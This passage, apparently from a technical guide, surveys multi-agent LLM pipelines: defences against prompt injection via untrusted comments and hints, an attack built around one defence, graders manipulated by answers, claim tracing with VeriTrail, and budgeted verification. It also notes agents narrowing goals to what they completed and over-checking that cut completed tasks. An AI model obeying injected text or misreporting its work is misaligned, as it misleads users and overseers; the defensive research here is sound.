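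### Short hints and marked quotations

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict design, in which the reader can see the acting agent's progress and send it hints of up to 100 characters about what to do next. Because the reader knows what the acting agent has already found, it can use the hints to supply what is missing instead of summarising the whole bug report. The acting agent repaired none of 232 programs without communication and 62.5% with hints, about the same as an unprotected agent (61.2%).

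In a separate set of office tasks, where hints could be 200 characters long, the overall completion rate also held up, but the rate for tasks in the messaging program Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Hints of 100 characters or fewer roughly doubled the cost of a software repair and lacked the guarantee that comes with restricted fields. Hu and colleagues screened every hint and told the acting agent not to treat it as an instruction, but an attack designed around their defence succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases.

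A marked quotation preserves more, because the acting agent sees the original words labeled as untrusted. The recall experiment included a mild version of this, with the comments placed under the neutral heading "Threads community comments", separate from the official evidence. The comments still influenced the agents, but an explicit warning might have worked better.

Stronger separation has had mixed results. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) had seven models grade answers that tried to manipulate the grader. The researchers put the answers in the part of the prompt reserved for tool results, which models are supposed to trust least. In 60 comparisons with ordinary prompts, this made the models measurably easier to manipulate in 29 and harder in one. A plain warning not to trust the text sometimes helped. Before relying on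 a label, a developer should therefore test it on the model that will read it.

Some tasks can't be done from fields or hints. If a user asks what the public is saying about a recall, the comments are the original source, and an agent that sees only a list of topics can't report them faithfully. David C passes on a rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more power than that person would. Under this rule, an agent that reads Threads comments could quote them in a report, but it couldn't send emails or change files on the user's behalf.

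Hsu and colleagues didn't measure their chains' token use, running time or loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. Having three agents read the official evidence takes about three times as much reading as having one do it, and nearly half of the original shift still remained in the third agent's judgement. When the decision doesn't require the comments, leaving them out from the start takes less reading and avoids the shift altogether.

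## Tracing a claim back through layers of summaries

In the recall experiment, the comments changed the agents' judgements but rarely left a specific claim to check. Many upstream errors, however, lead the final report to state something that none of its sources support. Comparing the report with the sources can expose such a claim, but it can't show which agent introduced it. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a Microsoft Research method of the same name that does both. It traces a claim from the final text back through the intermediate summaries to the original sources.

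### A graph of texts

VeriTrail needs a graph of texts joined by arrows. The graph starts with the original passages and ends with the final text, with everything that models wrote along the way in between. An arrow runs from one text to another if a model had the first in its context when it wrote the second. If a model condenses five passages into one summary, the graph gains six texts and five arrows. Each text also has a stage number, which is 1 for the original passages and rises towards the final text.

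Each arrow marks text that a model could have used, whether or not it did. A final report may have 50 summaries upstream, only three of which matter to a particular sentence, so VeriTrail has to find the relevant summaries separately for every claim.

### Following one claim back

Metropolitansky and Larson describe a final text claiming that Company X "acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare". One upstream summary mentions an acquisition in 2020, another mentions a second acquisition that year, and a third says that the company's 2020 acquisitions focused on expanding into healthcare. Only the three summaries together support the claim. A checker that compared the claim with one summary at a time would wrongly reject it.

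VeriTrail goes through five steps:

1. **Extract and split.** A model breaks the final text into claims that make sense on their own, then splits each claim into parts. Here the parts are the two acquisitions and their purpose. They help the model look for evidence, but the verdict covers the whole claim.
2. **Select.** Software divides the texts just upstream into numbered sentences. A model returns the numbers of those that strongly suggest the claim, or any part of it, is true or false, and writes a short summary of them. In the example, it should pick a sentence from each of the three summaries.
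3. **Judge.** A model decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim, doesn't fully support it, or is inconclusive. Here it supports the claim.
4. **Move back.** After a verdict of "fully supported" or "inconclusive", VeriTrail turns to the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence and ignores the rest. After "not fully supported", it turns to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
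5. **Stop.** VeriTrail repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has judged the claim against the original passages, has no texts left to check, or has reached a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

If the original passages confirmed both acquisitions but said only that Company X was considering healthcare, the second round would end in "not fully supported". Because the summaries supported the claim but the passages didn't fully support it, VeriTrail would report that the error arose when a model wrote the summaries. It wouldn't identify the third summary as the source, but a person could by comparing the saved sentences.

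If even the texts just upstream don't support the claim, VeriTrail attributes the error to the final step. Microsoft's introduction to the method, *VeriTrail*, gives an example from a set of news articles. The final answer claimed that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. One upstream text said that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales, and an earlier one said that they influence China's electric-car market. Neither supports the full claim, because the final step dropped the "may" and applied the point about weak sales to China.

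In the other example, the claim was that legislators had tried to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the United States. VeriTrail traced it through three layers to a remark by a man named Stein, who had told a reporter about a North Carolina bill to cap the price of insulin. The verdict of "fully supported" is defensible, but a reader of the final answer might imagine something much larger than one state's bill. Unlike the verdict, the trail of sentences shows how little evidence supports the claim.

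### What the sentence numbers guarantee

The model in step 2 returns only sentence numbers, and the software looks up the sentences. If a number matches no sentence, the software discards it. Every quotation in the trail is therefore an actual sentence from one of the texts.

The model can still pick the wrong sentences. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* tested a similar request, in which a model had to give the line numbers behind an answer it had produced.

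For about half of the selections in that 2026 paper, the same model no longer gave its original answer when shown only the selected lines.

VeriTrail's verdict step can lose information too, because it relies partly on summaries. The judging model reads original passages in full, but for intermediate texts it reads the summary from step 2, since a sentence such as "He served as its CEO" means little alone. In one case, VeriTrail was checking the claim that Nike's clothing sales by volume had fallen in North America. The selecting model found the right line but missed the heading "North America" several lines above it. Its summary mentioned only "a region", so the judging model rejected a true claim.

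### When to stop

The setting $q$ is the number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts that ends the search. With $q=1$, VeriTrail rejects a claim at the first such verdict. With $q=3$, it needs three in a row, so a later round can still find support for a claim like the one about Nike. Raising $q$ reduces false alarms, but it also misses more errors and costs more to run.

A claim can also be approved because of a high $q$ even though no summary passed it on. If the final model adds a fact from its training that is also in the sources, the first rounds fail and the last one succeeds, but the claim is faithful to the sources only by luck.

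### Books and news articles

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two sets of claims. The first contains 734 claims from summaries of 22 books averaging 118,000 tokens each. A model had summarised each passage of a book, then summarised groups of summaries until one remained. The second contains 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles totalling 1.19 million tokens. Those answers came from GraphRAG, in which a model extracts entities such as people and organisations from the articles, writes reports on groups of related entities, drafts partial answers from the reports and combines the drafts. The graph for each question had 114,368 texts on average.

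Human labels marked 14% of the book claims and 26% of the news claims as not fully supported. A checker that approved every book claim would therefore be right 86% of the time while catching nothing. Macro F1 avoids rewarding this. It uses the F1 score described earlier, which combines precision and recall, but calculates it once for supported claims and once for unsupported ones and averages the two:

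$$\text{macro }F_1=\tfrac12\left(F_1^{\text{supported}}+F_1^{\text{unsupported}}\right).$$

The checker that approves everything scores about 93 on supported claims and 0 on unsupported ones, for a macro F1 of about 46.

The table compares VeriTrail with two simpler approaches. Passage retrieval searches the sources for the 15 passages most similar in meaning to the claim and gives them to a model. Whole-source checking gives the model the entire book or all the articles. The counts are calculated from the published rates and leave out claims that any method found inconclusive. Each pair of figures lists books first, then news.

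| Method | Macro F1 | Errors caught (of 96; of 127) | False alarms (of 611; of 390) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, $q=1$ | 74.0; 76.6 | 83; 114 | 105; 93 | $0.90; $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, $q=3$ | 84.5; 79.5 | 68; 71 | 22; 13 | $1.20; $2.12 |
| Passage retrieval | 69.6; 75.1 | 67; 73 | 102; 37 | $0.12; $0.04 |
| Whole source, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.1; 49.8 | 30; 89 | 59; 214 | $0.38; $3.37 |
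| Whole source, GPT-4.1 Mini | 60.7; 62.9 | 17; 37 | 8; 24 | $0.06; $0.54 |

VeriTrail with $q=3$ caught about as many errors as passage retrieval, but it scored higher because it raised far fewer false alarms (22 instead of 102 on books). With $q=1$, it caught many more errors than retrieval and raised about the same number of false alarms on books, but two and a half times as many on news.

The better setting depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a person reviews every flagged claim, 105 false alarms may be acceptable for the sake of catching 15 more errors, but not if software deletes flagged claims automatically. Even by macro F1, the news results don't clearly show which setting is better. In a random subset with about a third of the claims, $q=1$ scored higher than $q=3$ (80.7 versus 76.9), but in the full set it scored lower.

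The labels are also uncertain. Five people labelled the news claims, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some disagreements were mistakes, but others were reasonable differences about what a claim meant. Small gaps between methods could therefore come from the labelling rather than the methods.

### What a check costs

The VeriTrail and retrieval results in the table come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. At its prices, checking all 560 news claims costs about $1,190 using VeriTrail with $q=3$ and $22 using retrieval. Metropolitansky and Larson put human labelling at $2.41 per news claim, slightly more than VeriTrail. But that figure covers four paid annotators who each labelled every claim, so one annotator cost about 60 cents per claim. They also had an easier job, because they received only the nine or ten articles most likely to matter and didn't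 trace anything.

With a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and $q=1$, VeriTrail cost 9 cents per book claim and 14 cents per news claim and still outperformed the simpler methods.

Costs stay manageable because VeriTrail skips most of the graph. With $q=3$, it checked an average of 47% of the texts for a book claim and 1% (roughly 1,100 of 114,368) for a news claim. Working backwards also helps because the search has usually narrowed by the time it reaches the original passages, which are the longest texts.

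### Whether tracing improves detection

Unlike passage retrieval, VeriTrail follows claims through the summaries and has a model read the candidate sentences instead of searching by similarity. To separate the effects of these two differences, Metropolitansky and Larson built a hybrid that follows the summaries but finds evidence by similarity. The table gives macro F1 on the subset, with $q=1$ for VeriTrail and the best setting for each of the other two methods.

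| Method | How it finds evidence | Follows the summaries | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail | A model reads the sentences | Yes | 69.2 | 81.2 |
| Hybrid | Similarity search | Yes | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Passage retrieval | Similarity search | No | 66.6 | 72.2 |
| Not tested | A model reads the sentences | No | – | – |

Following the summaries improved the results of similarity search on news but made them worse on books, so VeriTrail's advantage on books came from having a model read the sentences. The missing fourth combination would have a model read the original source sentence by sentence, without tracing. That might detect errors as well as VeriTrail does for a single book, but for 1,479 articles the model would have to read more than a million tokens for every claim.

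Whole-source checking did badly partly because of the models. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 Mini from early 2025, and the articles didn't all fit into GPT-4.1 Mini's context, so it typically received about 80% of them. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,452 questions about real PDFs, giving them either every page or only the three pages that a search program rated most relevant.

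| Model | Three retrieved pages | All pages | The correct pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 81.7% |

Reading everything hurt the older Gemini model but helped the strongest ones, and Opus 5.5 came within three points of the accuracy it had when given exactly the right pages. However, the models were answering questions rather than checking claims, and they read long PDFs in batches and then combined their findings, which adds a layer of notes. Even so, a current model reading the whole source would probably do much better against VeriTrail than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. VeriTrail would also improve with a better model, so its lead in detecting errors could shrink or survive, but checking a claim directly against the source still wouldn't show which step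 went wrong.

### Where the errors arose

In the book summaries, VeriTrail traced 20% of the errors it caught to the summaries of single passages, 47% to the next layer, where a model combined those summaries, and 32% to the final summary. In the news answers, the largest share, 41%, arose in the reports on groups of related entities, and 22% arose in the final answer. In both systems, the most errors arose at a stage where a model merged several texts that models had already written. This fits Liu's finding that repeated compression caused most of the damage in the hidden-rules games.

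The percentages are based on few claims, about 24 for books and 32 for news in each version of VeriTrail that Metropolitansky and Larson compared. The versions largely agreed on which stages were worst. But nobody labelled the stage where each error actually occurred, and versions of the same method can make the same mistakes.

Knowing which stage introduced an error lets a developer correct it there. GraphRAG wrote its reports once and used them for all 20 questions. If a report contains an error, correcting one answer leaves the error in place for the next question. A developer who knows which report is wrong can fix it, then follow the arrows forward to every answer that used the report.

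Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three newer research systems that write reports with citations. Their method compares each agent's output only with that agent's input. If the output passes, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting text. It also distinguishes invented content from missing or incomplete citations. Human annotators agreed with the method on 76% of 50 test sentences.

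In Nvidia's AI-Q, the lead agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, although it made mistakes in only 31% of the sentences sampled from its work, compared with 71% for the researcher agents that wrote notes for it. Many of the researchers' mistakes presumably never reached the report. The method also works backward from the report and stops at the first agent that made an error, so if the lead agent mishandled a claim that a researcher had already distorted, the method attributes the error only to the lead agent.

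AI-Q's search agents made mistakes in 4% of the extracts they took from single documents, but in 62% of their summaries of all the documents found in a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages the notes cited. The share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the quality of the reports didn't measurably change. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information raised the share almost as much, to 69.6%. The standard errors were three to four points, so neither of these gains is certain. The accuracy of individual citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

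### What tracing can't see

Tracing starts from the final text, so it can't find facts missing from it. In the drug example, every earlier text, including the original report, supports the overview's statement that "the drug reduced symptoms in a trial of adults". VeriTrail would mark that statement as supported, and the lost age limit would not appear in the result. Tracing would also miss the explanations and warnings left out of the company summaries.

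An omission can also cause tracing to attribute an error to the wrong agent. When the third agent recommends the drug to everyone, VeriTrail finds no support in the overview and attributes the error to the last step. But the first agent had already dropped the age limit, and changing only the third agent's instructions would not fix that omission.

Which step is to blame for an error depends partly on how blame is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the one after which failure was inevitable. By that definition, if one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, the checker is to blame. VeriTrail would identify the stage where the invented fact first appeared. A developer may need both answers, the first to repair the check and the second to reduce errors.

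Finding omissions requires starting from the source with a list of facts to look for in each later text, like Liu's list for the hidden-rules games.

### What a system must record

Tracing is possible only if the system saved the right material while it ran. The researchers who made the original book summaries hadn't kept all the intermediate ones, so Metropolitansky and Larson had to generate the upper layers again. A system needs to store:

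- the full text of every intermediate output, with a permanent number;
- which agent wrote it, at which step and with what instructions;
- everything in that agent's context at the time, including tool outputs and the parts of files it opened;
- the original documents as the agents read them.

Many logs record what the agents wrote but not what they read. To measure how much this matters, Chen and colleagues had a model look for the decisive step in 220 failed runs. It found the right step in 30% of cases with full logs, but in only 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. It named the right agent in 66% of cases with full logs and 54% without that information. The model usually picked the wrong step even with full logs, but these were failures of whole tasks, which may be harder to trace than a single unsupported claim.

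Since web pages can change, Hirsch and colleagues checked claims against the copies in each system's log instead of downloading the pages again. They also used the log to reject any cited address the system had never opened. Anthropic's citation agent matches the finished report directly to the documents, so its citations don't record which subagent's summary the lead agent relied on.

A system can also attach the source to each claim as it passes between agents, which leaves less to reconstruct later. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims that lacked adequate evidence through chains of five small models. In chains that used one model throughout, 63% of the claims kept their original meaning when each model received only the previous model's text, and 97% did when each also received the claim's source, evidence,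 history and a label saying whether it had support. Part of the gain may have come from the format, because the models in the second group filled in a form with a field for the claim and may have simply copied it.

An unsupported claim may be false even if its meaning is preserved, so its label has to be preserved too. At each step, between 84% and 94% of the outputs kept all the accompanying information. If failures at different steps were independent, only about 60% of the claims would keep it through all five. Software could avoid these losses by storing the source and label itself and attaching them to the claim at every handoff. This works while the claim stays separate, but once an agent merges three claims into one sentence, something has to work out which sources still apply. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists this as an open problem for long runs.

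## Choosing which claims to check against the source

An agent that receives a source with every claim can check any claim, but it can rarely afford to check them all. VeriTrail cost between one and two dollars per claim on the news articles. At that price, verifying a report with 200 claims would cost $200 to $400, and much of that money would be spent on claims that wouldn't change anyone's decision if they were wrong.

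### What makes a claim load-bearing

Suppose an agent is using another agent's summary to recommend whether a small firm should sign a contract with a software supplier. The summary opens by calling the supplier the market leader. It gives the head office as Leeds and the staff as about 400, noting that sources disagree on the number. Further down, it mentions that the supplier guarantees its price for three years.

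A claim is load-bearing if replacing it with a plausible correction, while leaving everything else alone, would change the decision. If the supplier turns out to be second in its market, to have 300 staff or to be based in Bradford, the firm should still sign. If the price guarantee lasts only one year, the firm should probably choose a rival. The price guarantee is therefore load-bearing, although the market position is more prominent, the staff number is more doubtful and the address is easier to check. The correction has to be plausible because a wild one, such as a supplier with no staff, could make almost any claim look important.

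The same claim can need checking for one decision and not for another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. Although the address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, the agent can reasonably use it unchecked to send printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

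Whether a claim is worth checking also depends on the other facts. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who must be both resident and employed. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision if the applicant has a job, but an applicant without a job is ineligible either way.

### The rule and an example

Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is wrong, $f$ the chance that correcting it would change the decision, and $L$ the loss from a wrong decision. Leaving the claim unchecked then costs $pfL$ on average. A check that finds the error with probability $d$ saves that share of the loss, so it is worth its cost $c$ when

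$$d\,p\,f\,L>c.$$

Take $L$ = $10,000, $d$ = 0.9 and $c$ = $5 for the software contract.

| Claim | $p$ | $f$ | Value of checking | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier guarantees its price for three years | 0.05 | 0.6 | $270.00 | +$265.00 |
| The supplier has about 400 staff | 0.3 | 0.001 | $2.70 | −$2.30 |

Checking the price guarantee is worth a hundred times as much as checking the staff number, even though the staff number is six times as likely to be wrong. An agent with a fixed budget would start with the claims where checking is worth the most per dollar spent.

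All these inputs are guesses, and some conclusions depend on them more than others do. Checking the guarantee would still be worthwhile if the chance of an error were one in a thousand, but doubling $f$ to 0.002 would be enough to make the staff number worth checking.

The downstream agent can also make its own mistakes, which checking its input won't prevent. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) therefore multiplies the benefit of a check by $1-g$, where $g$ is the chance that the agent fails regardless of its input. If $g$ were 0.3, checking the guarantee would be worth $189 instead of $270.

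### When checking does harm

The rule assumes that a check never rejects a true claim. Suppose it does so with probability $a$, the agent believes it, and turning down a good contract costs as much as signing a bad one. The value of the check, before its cost, becomes

$$fL\,[\,dp-a(1-p)\,].$$

For the price guarantee, a false-alarm rate of only 4.7% cancels the benefit of checking, because the claim is true 95% of the time and the check has far more chances to reject a true claim than to catch a false one. VeriTrail's false-alarm rate on books was 3.6% at its more cautious setting and 17% at its more sensitive one. When a claim is probably true, a rejection should therefore prompt a second check before it changes the decision.

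Checking everything has done harm in experiments. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where agents carry out tasks, Wang and colleagues found that checking everything reduced harmful outcomes from 19.5% of episodes to 8.5%, but also reduced completed tasks from 35.5% to 11%. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) reports that always verifying a model's answers turned some right answers into wrong ones, and that verifying selectively avoided this. It also reports that giving the model more room for its first attempt could be a better use of resources than any later check.

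The calculation changes again when an agent can decline to act. Wang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect check, increasing the possible loss from a mistake can first make checking worthwhile and then make it pointless. Suppose an agent has a parcel to send, and the address has a 10% chance of being out of date. A $1 check is right 95% of the time, and not sending the parcel costs $20. Let $V$ be the loss if the parcel goes to the wrong place.

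| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Send without checking | $0.10V$ |
| Check, and send only if the check confirms the address | $\$3.80+0.005V$ |
| Don't send | $20 |

The $3.80 is the price of the check plus the expected loss from the 14% chance that it contradicts the address and the agent forgoes the delivery. The agent should send the parcel unchecked if $V$ is below $40, check the address if $V$ is between $40 and $3,240, and decline the delivery without checking if $V$ is higher. Above $3,240, the risk is too high even if the check confirms the address, so the agent needs a more reliable check.

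### Choosing by uncertainty

Several systems choose what to check mainly by estimating $p$. *EAVer* (2026) prompts a model to split a text into claims, rate its confidence in each and group them by subject. The model searches for evidence on a group only if it contains a claim with medium or low confidence, with one search per group. *SimulRAG* (2025) also uses uncertainty to choose which claims to check, and checks them with a scientific simulator. In the contract example, a system like these might look up the staff number and skip the price guarantee.

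Uncertainty also predicts errors better in some cases than in others. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested three small models on 500 programming tasks and two of them on 5,000 maths problems. The checking budget was a tenth of what checking every answer would require. When Qwen3-8B's maths answers were chosen by uncertainty and the resources needed to check them, 52% of the checked answers were wrong, compared with 24% when they were chosen at random. For GPT-4o-mini's programs, the share was 51% with either method.

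In the most expensive quarter of the programming tasks, 71% of Qwen's answers were wrong, but the uncertainty score had no statistically significant relationship to which answers were wrong. Comparing answers only with others of similar cost raised the share of LLaMA3-8B's checked programs that were wrong from 71% to 88%. For Qwen's maths answers, it lowered the share of checked answers that were wrong from 52% to 32%. Yang counted every error equally, so these tests don't measure how well a method finds the errors that matter.

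Choosing what to check by the stage of the work can be more effective than checking at regular intervals. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), coding agents solved 76.6% of their tasks when a verifier checked only the closing steps, which were 4% of the total, and 75.0% when it checked every fifth step, or 21% of the total. The difference in tasks solved is small, but checking only the closing steps took about a fifth as many checks.

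### An experiment on importance

Nakayashiki (2026), *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, is the most direct test of choosing which claims to check by their importance. An agent inherits six one-line notes about a business, each linked to a source record, and may open two records before choosing among five actions. According to one note, a targeted discount lost customers and must not be used again. An agent that opens this note's source also sees a newer record withdrawing the prohibition. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting.

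When six Claude and GPT models chose which records to open, they opened the critical one in about a fifth of episodes, while random choice would have reached it in a third. In the main run, 77.3% of decisions followed the outdated note. Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the critical record. The table shows how many decisions out of 150 agreed with the current record, both in a later repeat of the experiment and in a version with three prohibitions, only one of which was outdated.

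| Which two records the agent read | One prohibition | Three prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | 24 | 16 |
| One slot given to a non-critical record | 35 | – |
| One slot given to the critical record | 145 | 149 |
| The agent's own choice, after advice to prefer notes that state a limit | – | 150 |

Across six runs and 16 models, forcing agents to use one of their existing checks on the critical record improved decisions by 61 to 81 percentage points. Forcing this check changed almost nothing when the prohibition still applied. Agents were also more likely to open the critical record on their own when they had more checks, doing so in 17% of episodes with two checks and 89% with four.

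Nakayashiki knew which record was critical, so the gain measures the value of perfect selection, not what an agent can achieve alone. A developer could use the advice to prefer notes that state a limit on a possible action. It worked extremely well here, but the outdated limit was on the action the agent wanted to take. Elsewhere, an agent following the same advice could use every check on limits that are still correct. Showing agents the date of the latest source record didn't measurably help.

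Wang and colleagues tested a system that estimates importance for itself. It lists the facts a proposed action relies on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and checks a fact only if the result could change whether the agent acts. In one test, they kept the evidence and the action the same and changed only the size of the possible loss. The system checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. In the high-loss cases, it let no harmful action through, but when it ignored the size of the loss, it let through 64.2%.

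On 640 simulated assistant tasks, the system spent 34% less on checks than a fixed checking plan, and neither approved a harmful action. But both were very cautious: the system approved an action in only 44% of the cases it judged, and the fixed plan in 39%. When Wang and colleagues moved the core of the system to AppWorld, it spent 21% less on checks but completed slightly fewer tasks (28.0% against 30.5%), and 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action it had approved.

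Models without such a system also run checks that aren't worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could test a collaborator before relying on it, and in 32 of them the best choice was not to test. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose to run a test that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

### Claims that matter only together

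Suppose the contract summary also says that the supplier answers support calls within an hour and that customers rate its support highly. If either claim is wrong, the firm can still rely on the other, so $f$ is perhaps 0.001 for each. Checking either is worth only 45 cents if $p$ is 0.05. But both claims come from the supplier's brochure. If the brochure is wrong about support, both claims are wrong, so $f$ rises to 0.6 and the check is worth $270.

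The remedy is to group claims by source, correct each group at once and see whether the decision changes. This takes far fewer trials than testing every pair, since 20 claims make 190 pairs. Rereading the brochure will show whether the upstream agent misreported it, but the firm needs another source, such as a current customer, to learn whether the brochure is true.

A definition from school admissions also handles claims that back each other up. In *Selective Verification of Priority Claims in School Choice*, Bansal, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) call a claim pivotal if its truth would change a school's choice under at least one possible outcome of the other unchecked claims. Two claims that back each other up are both pivotal, because each would decide the matter if the other turned out to be false. Their procedure checks one pivotal claim, then works out which claims are still pivotal.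 In their basic simulation, which assumed that checks never make mistakes, this gave every student the same place as full checking with 76% fewer checks. The procedure ignores how likely each claim is to be wrong, so an agent that can check only a few claims would still need to rank the pivotal ones.

Sometimes two checks are useful only as a pair. Wang and colleagues tested their system with and without the ability to plan two checks together. Without it, the system ran a check only if that check alone could change the decision. It often ran no checks and declined to act, so it carried out only 17% of the safe actions. Planning checks together raised that to 100%, and average spending on checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21 units.

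Many small errors can together change a decision even when no single one would. Suppose a firm will go ahead with a project if it costs less than $1 million, and a summary lists forty items at $24,500 each, for a total of $980,000. If every estimate is 3% too low, the real total is $1,009,400, but correcting any single item adds only $735 and leaves the total under $1 million. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel out, so a summariser that consistently errs in one direction, as the models that overstated research findings did, is more dangerous.

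Checking five items chosen at random would expose this, since all five would be too low. A random sample also tests the estimates of $p$ and $f$, because the checking rule alone would never select a claim that had been wrongly rated unimportant. A developer might set aside a tenth of the budget for random checks. These checks can also influence what upstream agents write. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) argues that even partial audits can discipline agents' reports if the receiver gives less weight to proposals that nobody can verify.

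A small random sample often misses a few isolated errors, and it becomes more likely to miss them as the text grows, which is the central point of *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026). If two of 20 claims are wrong, checking five at random finds at least one error 45% of the time. If two of 100 are wrong, the chance falls to 10%. Random checks are therefore best used in addition to checking the most important claims, which is better suited to finding a single serious error.

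### When a model misjudges what its conclusion rests on

The easiest way to estimate $f$ is to ask the model which claims its decision depends on, but its answer may be wrong. In the recall experiment, the agents' written reasons rarely included a claim from the comments that had shifted their judgements. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly with 207 pieces of evidence from contract and eligibility cases, 85 of which could change the decision. A Qwen model with four billion parameters judged 60% correctly, while answering "not critical" every time would have scored 59%. Special training raised the model's score to 68%, which is still a weak basis for skipping a check. Larger models may do better.

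The same untrained model recognised whether the decision had changed with a balanced accuracy of 83% when it could compare the case before and after an actual edit, but only 59% when it had to imagine the edit. (Balanced accuracy averages the scores on cases where the answer is yes and cases where it is no, so guessing scores 50%.) The two tests used different sets of questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a developer should run the substitution instead of asking the model to predict its result.

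The test needs only the summary, so it can be cheaper than opening the source. For a 1,000-token summary with 20 claims, making one new decision per claim means reading 20,000 tokens and writing perhaps 6,000. That costs about 20 cents at the Opus 5.5 prices used earlier, while reading a 100,000-token source once costs 40 cents. A single trial isn't conclusive, because a close decision can change by chance. When a model reread the same company filings, its decision changed for 7% of them. A developer should repeat the trials for close decisions and try more than one plausible correction.

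### Two verifiers that gather their own evidence

More claims are worth checking when each check takes fewer resources. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents Sauron, which grades an agent's finished work against a list of criteria, using the record of what the agent did and the files and data it left behind. Sauron uses fewer resources by sharing evidence.

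In one example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report. One criterion is that the report's total for Amazon matches the account data, and another is that the agent looked up the bank account before giving the total. A small model groups these criteria because they need the same evidence. An investigating agent then searches the report and the record, opening only short passages, and finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.

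Before the investigator can use these numbers, it must submit each one as a claim with the exact location of its source. Software retrieves the source again and compares exact values. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model judges it from the cited passage alone, without the investigator's reasoning. Another step accepts the investigator's verdict only if the verified claims support it, and saves those claims as a receipt. Both criteria can use the same verified evidence, but each gets its own verdict. Any criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as not met.

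Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron and four other verifiers against human judgements on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. All five verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol. The F1 score measures how well each verifier found criteria that the agent had failed to meet.

| Verifier | What it can inspect besides the agent's answer | F1 | Cost per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final files and data, and the record | 0.96 | $0.12 |
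| Gandalf | Final files and data | 0.92 | $0.15 |
| Archipelago | Changes to files and data | 0.92 | $0.80 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | $0.03 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final files and data, and the record | 0.52 | $0.09 |

Agent-as-a-Judge had the same access to the evidence as Sauron but did worst, so access alone was not enough. A test with planted faults supported this conclusion. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of clean runs, while Gandalf, even with the full record added to its context, caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

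On a smaller set, investigating each criterion separately raised Sauron's cost by 63% without improving its accuracy. Putting the whole record in context tripled the cost and raised F1 by 0.01. Skipping claim verification cut the cost by 40% and lowered F1 by 0.03.

If checking a contract cost 12 cents a claim, even the supplier's staff number would be worth checking. But Sauron is cheap because each criterion specifies what to look for. When Sanayei and colleagues used it to search 148 records for 21 general kinds of error, it was more accurate than two alternatives but cost about twice as much, because ruling out an error can require examining the whole record.

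*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also works out what to check. One model turns an agent's run into a graph showing which claims depend on which. The system doesn't check recorded actions that no other claim depends on. Another model writes the requirements for the final result from the task and basic information about the starting files. It doesn't see the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't narrow the goal to the part it completed. A critic then looks for results that would meet the requirements but fail the task, or the reverse.

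Separate models propose a way to test each requirement, run the test and review the evidence. Ordinary software then applies fixed rules to calculate the verdict, and it never counts a missing or failed test as a pass. The verdict on the final result depends on whether it meets the requirements, so a mistake in the agent's reasoning doesn't cause a working result to fail.

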